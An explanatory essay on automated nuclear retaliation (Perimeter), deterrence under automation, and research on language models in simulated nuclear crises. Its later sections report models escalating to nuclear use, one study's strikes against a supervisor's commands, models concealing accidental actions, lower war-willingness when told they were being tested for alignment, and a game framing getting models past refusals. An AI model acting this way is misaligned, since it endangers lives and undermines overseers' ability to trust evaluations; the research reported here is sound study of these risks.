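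Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 10 to one and 3 to the other, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would start the war on purpose. But the state with more at stake could accept any risk of war below 1%, while the other would rather give way than accept a risk above 0.3%. If the first state does something that creates a 0.5% risk, the second should back down. This only works if the risk is real, and if 200 such crises each carried the full 0.5% risk, they would produce about one nuclear war.

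Schwartz and Horowitz argue in their main article, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), that an automatic launch system can provide both the commitment and the element of chance. A state can put its missiles on high alert or let junior officers launch them, but a person must still decide to fire. A computer applies its rule whatever the consequences, unless programmers have written them into the rule. The leader only has to switch the system on, perhaps weeks before the point when a person would lose their nerve. The system may also malfunction, so switching it on adds a risk that the other side must take into account.

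An override lets people stop a mistake, but it weakens the commitment to retaliate because an enemy can hope that somebody will use it. The system also cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine deters no one because its builders have not yet announced it. Two decades later, the Soviet Union switched on a real retaliation system without telling the United States.

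### How Perimeter works

The system's name is Perimeter, though many Western writers call it Dead Hand. It went into operation in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them or cut them off from their missiles, and that the missile defences President Reagan was proposing would then stop whatever the survivors managed to launch. Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), an edited volume, contains two descriptions of the system. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, gives this sequence for its semi-automatic mode:

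1. The leadership sends a preliminary command that allows the nuclear forces to accept a launch order.
2. Sensors look for the tremors, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet territory would cause.
3. If they find them, the system checks whether its communication links to the leadership still work.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
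5. The officers can fire command rockets, which radio launch orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

In the same volume, Petr Topychkanov describes Perimeter as able to retaliate without the bunker officers. By his account, sensor data alone can put the system on alert. It then sends a yes-or-no query to the General Staff, which consults the president if he is alive. If the General Staff does not reply, the query goes to the president's nuclear briefcase and then to any command centre of the missile forces. If nobody replies, Perimeter starts the retaliation itself. Authorised people can see each change of status and cancel it at any stage.

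In Borrie's account, a person remains in the loop, although a very junior one. In Topychkanov's account, commanders are on the loop as long as any of them can answer, and after that nobody is in or on it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. According to a standard book on Russian nuclear forces, only the command rockets went into use, not the full system. But Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the missile forces, said in 2009 that the whole system worked and that Russia kept upgrading it.

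Perimeter's secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders than if it was meant to frighten the United States. Without Perimeter, a leader warned of incoming missiles had to launch within minutes or risk losing the ability to launch. With it, he could switch the system on and wait to see whether the warning was true. That extra time to think is a real benefit. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, accept that this was the intention but think the danger outweighs this benefit, since the system could also make it easier for an accident to lead to nuclear war.

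It is unclear how much protection the bunker officers offer. Borrie quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who asks whether officers who have repeatedly drilled with a checklist would do anything except follow it. They would at least have better evidence than a missile warning, since an earthquake shakes the ground but does not release a burst of radiation. But an accidental warhead explosion would do both, and if it also destroyed a communications centre, the officers might have no one to ask.

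Russia took Perimeter out of operation in 1995, and the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was working again. In 2018 Viktor Esin, a retired general, confirmed that Russia had upgraded it. He warned that it would be ineffective if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. Automating the order to retaliate doesn't ensure that any missiles will be left to launch, and Russia had about 6,850 warheads in 2018, compared with the Soviet Union's 39,197 when Perimeter began operating.

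### An automatic threat over Estonia

Perimeter was a defensive system. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation would also help an aggressor. No state has openly tried this, so they ran three survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin has publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin would make the final decision in the non-automated version, while in the automated version a computer would make it, and Russian AI would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system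 was already on.

For the second and third experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. This made the two versions more alike and the test harder.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
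| What each person read | One version | One version | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | None (about 39% either way) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down slightly, possibly by chance | Down 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

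In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated version. Support for using missiles or aircraft still ranged from 42% to 47%. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and British nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to harden attitudes, and they suspect that the explicit nuclear threat had already done so, whether or not it was automated.

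The parliamentary result is the most striking and hardest to explain. According to the theory, automation makes people yield because it makes the threat more credible. The MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, yet fewer of them wanted to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down from a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

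Nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people. The p-value is about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. But the experiment tested three outcomes with the MPs, and a strict correction for three tests requires a p-value below 0.017. Each MP also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order of the versions and cite research that found such designs reliable.

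A survey also can't reproduce the fear, the advisers and the allies of a real crisis, and most MPs would not be the ones making the decision. More importantly, participants knew that the system was on. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a government would struggle to prove this to an enemy. It would not reveal the source code, and it would have a reason to bluff because an automatic system brings advantages. They think that even a slight suspicion might make the other side more cautious, but they call the effects in their surveys "modest" and do not recommend that anyone build such a system.

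The scenario also reverses the role of fear of retaliation in the reassuring argument, where it restrains a leader who would like to attack. In the Estonian case, the attack has already happened, and the machine is meant to frighten countries that might help the victim.

### Should the United States build one?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. As critics including Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less and less time to respond. A surprise attack might kill the president or cut the links to the missiles before anyone could give an order. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy would gain nothing by such an attack and would have less reason to try it.

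Depp and Scharre agree that the new weapons are a problem but would solve it by making American retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Missiles on a submarine that an enemy can't find don't have to be launched within minutes. This does less to help if the president can't give the order to launch, since a submarine crew still needs one. The older solution was to let other people give the order, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated that authority in various circumstances. An officer who has it might misuse it, but can also doubt a warning of an attack.

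During the Cold War the United States had command rockets much like Perimeter's. Borrie reports that it never connected them to an automatic system, for fear of an accident. If a modern version used machine learning, its operators might not understand how it reached a conclusion, and hackers might trigger or disable it. Its designers would also have almost no data on real nuclear attacks to train it with, though plenty on false alarms.

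### False alarms

In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, and the warning system showed an incoming nuclear attack. Staff checked the radars separately and found no sign of an attack. The following June, at 2.26 in the morning, NORAD telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter, who would have had a few minutes to decide, when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Technicians eventually blamed a computer chip.

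The Soviet Union had a worse warning system and a more dangerous policy, which was to launch as soon as it detected an attack. One of its several sources of warning was Oko, the satellite system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring on the night of 26 September 1983. When Oko reported five American missiles, Petrov had good reason to doubt it, because an attack meant to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate would hardly start with so few, and ground radars had not detected any. He and his team checked other intelligence and were still not certain, but he reported a malfunction. He reportedly said he had trusted his gut.

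Petrov's judgement was good, but it is less certain that he prevented a nuclear war. As Topychkanov points out in Boulanin's volume, the decision to launch was not Petrov's, and no other source supported Oko's alert. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have noticed the lack of confirmation and waited. They might also have launched, given the official policy and the few minutes they had.

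An automatic system that fired on Oko's data alone would have started a war, but one that also required confirmation from radar would have held fire. The lack of radar confirmation was one of Petrov's reasons too. His other reason, that five missiles made no sense as an attack, would have been harder to program because somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, draws the more general lesson that people need time between an alert and a response, and warns that faster military AI is taking that time away.

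### One real attack in a hundred alarms

Suppose that the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks. On a day without an attack, it gives a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but a warning system with a 99.9% chance of getting through a quiet day without a mistake sounds reliable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

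(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 in 100. In 100,000 days, which is about 274 years, the system would give roughly 100 false alarms and face one attack. A machine that fired at every alarm would have a 31% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in its first year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵).

Even if such a machine stopped every attack, it would prevent one in 274 years and make about 100 mistaken launches in that time. Assuming a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the machine would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 a day to be worth having.

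Requiring a second warning system to agree makes alarms much more reliable if the two systems fail independently. With the same error rates for both, a double alarm would be real about 91% of the time. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both systems, such as a shared computer or a hacker, a double alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. The United States follows this principle by requiring confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars. Depp and Scharre ask whether AI used in nuclear operations should likewise consist of two separate systems with different algorithms and training data.

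The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the probability of an attack rose to 1 in 100 a day during a severe crisis, and false alarms became no more common, a single alarm would be real about 91% of the time. Officers would be right to take it much more seriously. A machine could account for this only if someone kept giving it an updated estimate of the probability of an attack, and that estimate would be a human judgement.

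People can believe false alarms and dismiss real ones. An officer who dismisses 95% of false alarms might also dismiss 30% of real ones. With that officer deciding, the expected number of mistaken launches over the 274 years would fall from 100 to 5, and the chance of retaliating for a real attack would fall from 99% to 69%. This would hardly weaken deterrence. By the inequality used earlier for conventional war, an attacker who would gain 10 and lose 1,000 should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1%.

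A machine therefore adds little to a threat that an enemy already believes, such as the threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own cities. It adds more when a first strike could kill the people who give the orders, or when a leader threatens nuclear war over something that isn't worth one. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter is said to do, could help in the first case and would have far fewer false alarms. The Estonian threat is an example of the second case, and the machine in that scenario would fire on a warning alone.

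### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with India and Pakistan, have made some statement in favour of human control. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on the list.

| Statement | What it says people will control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
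|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Apparently, through the word "informing" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| Russia, 2026 | People play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the highest leaders | Unclear |
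| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Apparently, since it endorsed a 2024 document with the "informing and executing" wording |

In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy covers what happens after the president has decided, but not how the president should learn of an attack or who or what may recommend a response. A bill from April 2023 would have gone further in one respect, by denying funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

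In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States officially accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions while preferring "human judgement" for conventional weapons. The nuclear wording is stricter, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states have not specified which actions must stay under human oversight.

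A promise to keep humans involved in launch decisions could still permit a system like Perimeter. If Borrie's account is right, a few officers in a bunker make the final decision, so a person is involved even though everyone with political authority may be dead. Perimeter exists for when Russia's highest leaders cannot respond, so Russia's reference to those leaders may be less strict than it sounds. Such promises are also very difficult to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz nonetheless favour a binding agreement against automatic launch, because breaking a formal public promise would do a state more political damage.

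In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control and prevent it from starting a launch decision by itself. Most of these states opposed it. The Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation reports that 118 states voted in favour and nine against, and that the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

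AI is already used in the stages before a decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning are now "integral" to its mission and help it interpret vast amounts of data. The testimony does not mean that AI can launch weapons, but an officer who relies on an AI summary may not see what it leaves out, and automation bias can make a confidently worded summary hard to question.

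Small differences in the wording of an alert can matter at this stage. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

Kimball would keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems and would not let AI select nuclear targets. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, also wants a gap between warning and launch, with AI only supporting human decisions. A physical gap would stop a false alarm from automatically becoming a launch order, but it would not help a president who believes the alarm and has six minutes to decide. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) addresses that problem by calling on states to extend decision time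 and move away from launching on warning.

Depp and Scharre also ask whether it would be acceptable for a person to bring the president an algorithm's recommendation to carry out a nuclear attack. A human would deliver the advice and a human would make the decision, so the Biden–Xi statement and the American law would allow it. The promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president might allow it too, depending on whether the messenger has to understand the recommendation or only pass it on.

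## How AI models respond to threats in simulated crises

How an algorithm responds to an enemy's threats matters if it can recommend nuclear retaliation to a president. A language model could treat other people's losses as a reason not to attack, even though retaliation cannot hurt the model itself. Researchers have tested this by having models lead imaginary countries through a crisis.

### The first wargames

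Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, had language models run eight imaginary nations. Each turn, a nation's model chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear launches. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most severely was the only one not trained on human feedback, the usual method for making models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

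The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national-security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis, in which neither group had nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes to the scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not make the models safer and nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's commands.

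### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, wanted to see how models handle threats over many turns. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. A turn went as follows:

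1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and could add a threat about what would happen if the rival went further. The rival saw this only on the next turn.
4. It chose its real action, which did not have to match the announcement, from 30 options running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.
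5. The program revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

A player won outright by gaining enough territory. Otherwise, the game ended at a deadline or after 40 turns. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each of four levels of escalation. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
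|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons in every game, and both did in 95% of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, the study's best-known figure. But his count includes every option ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. Nuclear weapons may therefore have been used in fewer than 95% of games.

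The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which started with symbolic gestures of restraint. Their most accommodating choice was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

### Threats that did not work

Of 285 explicit "if you do this, we will do that" threats, 77 (27%) came just before the rival de-escalated. For nuclear actions, the rate was between 14% and 25%, depending on how Payne counts them. He concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

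Rivals de-escalated after 27% of threats, but this is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. The other 73% includes rivals that stayed at the same level, and a threat meant to stop a rival from going further may have worked in those cases. Payne also doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. A rate of 15% would mean that threats helped, while 40% would mean they backfired. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the figure mostly reflects how rivals responded to a player whose threats they had learned to ignore. However, Claude usually did act on its threats, and rivals de-escalated only slightly more often after its 34 threats (29%).

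Credible threats did not reliably produce caution either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn and the game ended after seven turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also rated each other as credible, but the game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 had earned a reputation for restraint, which other opponents exploited.

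GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of a tactical strike every time, compared with 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline. It won six out of eight games with a deadline, but lost all four games against other models without one. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mining concession, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that a nuclear strike could invite retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won.

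The game ended on that turn, so the rival could not retaliate, whereas a real enemy could have done so the next day. The deadline games also had more alarming storylines than the others, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storylines. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems peaceful when tested only in open-ended crises may act differently under a deadline.

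### All-out war by accident

Three games included an all-out nuclear attack, and two of these attacks came from the simulation's accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the rule turned both into all-out attacks on cities. Gemini launched the third attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected enemy first strike.

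These attacks are still relevant despite the rule, because GPT-5.2 had chosen to go as far as the final warning, one step below all-out war, where any accident would have caused that war. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected player knew that its action was unintended. Payne's prompts encouraged the models to consider revealing this, but none did, and their rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne notes that people often make the same mistake, explaining others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

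### Whether models count the costs

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a simpler decision. Each model played a leader who could start a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy, and rated its willingness to do so from 0 to 100. The scenario included forecasts that described five factors as high or low, which gave 32 combinations. The average rating was 20.7.

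A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations, measured against the variation in each model's own answers. High numbers of civilian victims lowered it by 0.81, high numbers of military victims by 0.33 and a high economic cost by 0.29. Models therefore respond to descriptions of losses even though they cannot suffer them. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models, which suggests that deterrence by denial might influence their advice more than deterrence by punishment. The evidence is indirect because the scenario contained no enemy threat and did not specify whose civilians would die.

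### The same question five times

Payne's games show what a model did once in a particular situation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when asked again. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

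In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a nuclear threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

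The models' recommendations varied widely by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some states do rely more on early nuclear threats. Adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points.

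A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. At least four of the five answers matched on 67% of prompts, and some of the differences were small, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

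Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply caution. Human advisers disagree too, and the study includes no human answers for comparison.

### What an adversary cannot predict

Suppose a state is considering seizing an island, and its rival threatens to sink the invasion fleet. In this hypothetical case, a model advising the first state recommends invading in 60% of runs without the threat and 20% with it. The threat changed the model's recommendations, but its effect on the state depends on how officials use them.

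| How officials use the model | Chance that its advice favours invasion, without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| One official asks once | 60% | 20% |
| Five ask, and the majority answer counts | 68% | 6% |
| Five ask, and an official who wants war needs only one answer in favour | 99% | 67% |

The rival can't see which of these procedures is in use. It might obtain a copy of the model and ask the same question a thousand times, but it would learn only the odds of each response, and even those would be wrong if the real prompt named a different country or contained different intelligence. Human leaders are also hard to predict, but a rival can study how they behaved over many years. A model's past behaviour is a less reliable guide because a software update can change how the model responds overnight.

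Unpredictability may frighten a rival into caution, as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But deterrence also requires reassuring the rival that it will be left alone if it backs down. If a model's advice on the same facts can be to do nothing in one run and to make a nuclear threat in the next, the rival can't be confident that backing down will end the danger, and it has more reason to strike first.

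Taking the majority of several answers would make the advice vary less. It would not help when the model's answers are evenly split, and it would make consistently bad advice look more trustworthy.

### From a game to a war

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' scores on a hidden scale. A threat against cities normally scored 350, but 850 once either side had used a nuclear weapon. This tripled its lead over all-out conventional war, which scored 100, from 250 to 750. The models were not given these numbers, but they were given the results of earlier turns. A concession could only lose territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. But GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for whole games under the same rules, so the scoring did not determine the models' behaviour.

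Payne's prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini launched its all-out attack, he told the players that the side striking first would probably survive and that waiting meant certain destruction. In another game with the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence about the enemy had significant gaps.

Several researchers tested GPT-5.2, and its responses varied widely with the set-up. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave it and eight other models one move in a game against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt made clear that the country's leaders expected to win. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike every time, even when it was certain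 to win without one. The difference fits the idea that possible retaliation restrains the model, but the tests differed in many other ways, and Touchent did not test a version in which the enemy could retaliate.

The texts that models learn from probably matter as well. Payne suspects that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons influenced his results. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, Touchent gave it the same English prompt and asked it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. In his main experiment, its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and millions of deaths, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent thinks this may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concentrates on their victims, but he could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models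 launched in most runs whatever the language.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. An army that tells a model it is being tested could therefore underestimate the model's willingness to start a war. Describing a decision as a game can have the opposite effect. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but were willing to choose one as a move in a board game.

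No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. People who wanted to win and knew that nobody would die might have used them just as often. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities, using the same briefings and options the students had received in four exercises, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones, depending on the model. Students and models both moved to more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. The result gives less support than Lamparth's study to the claim that models are unusually aggressive, though the comparison was with students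 rather than heads of government.

### Who makes the decision

Wargame results, however accurate, would matter little if leaders ignored the models. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that political leaders will not let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgement. He thinks authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share that power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear use, and most nuclear powers have pledged to keep people in charge of it.

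Singer is probably right that a president would not obey a chatbot that recommended a launch the president opposed. But leaders' judgements depend partly on what their staff show them. Suppose officials have ten minutes and ask a model to draft three responses to an attack. If all three involve force, the president may choose the mildest, overruling nobody, without hearing that someone could call the other side first. Payne's models never chose a concession, so it is reasonable to worry that a similar model would leave concessions off its list.

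A model can also influence a leader's decision by how it describes the rival. In Payne's deadline games, Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs just before the turn when GPT-5.2's action became an all-out attack. A leader who read such a forecast might keep pressing a rival that was about to strike. If the model instead presented an accident as a deliberate attack, the leader might retaliate for something nobody had ordered. In both cases, the leader would still fear retaliation but would be acting on a wrong estimate of the rival.

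Singer himself provides some of the best evidence for this reply. He notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, before advisers had time to argue against them. If new weapons leave less than ten minutes for a nuclear decision, as he expects, staff will have more reason to use a model's first draft and less time to correct it.

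In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official at the US National Security Council, suggests that AI could also help a president identify targets that matter less to the political aim and targets that other weapons have probably already destroyed. This could mean fewer nuclear strikes. Vaddi also imagines a president approving a single option, after which autonomous systems already in the region attack their targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way, and he is looking roughly 30 years ahead. The president's one decision would then cover every later strike, and its quality would depend heavily on how well the president understood the option that the software had helped to prepare.
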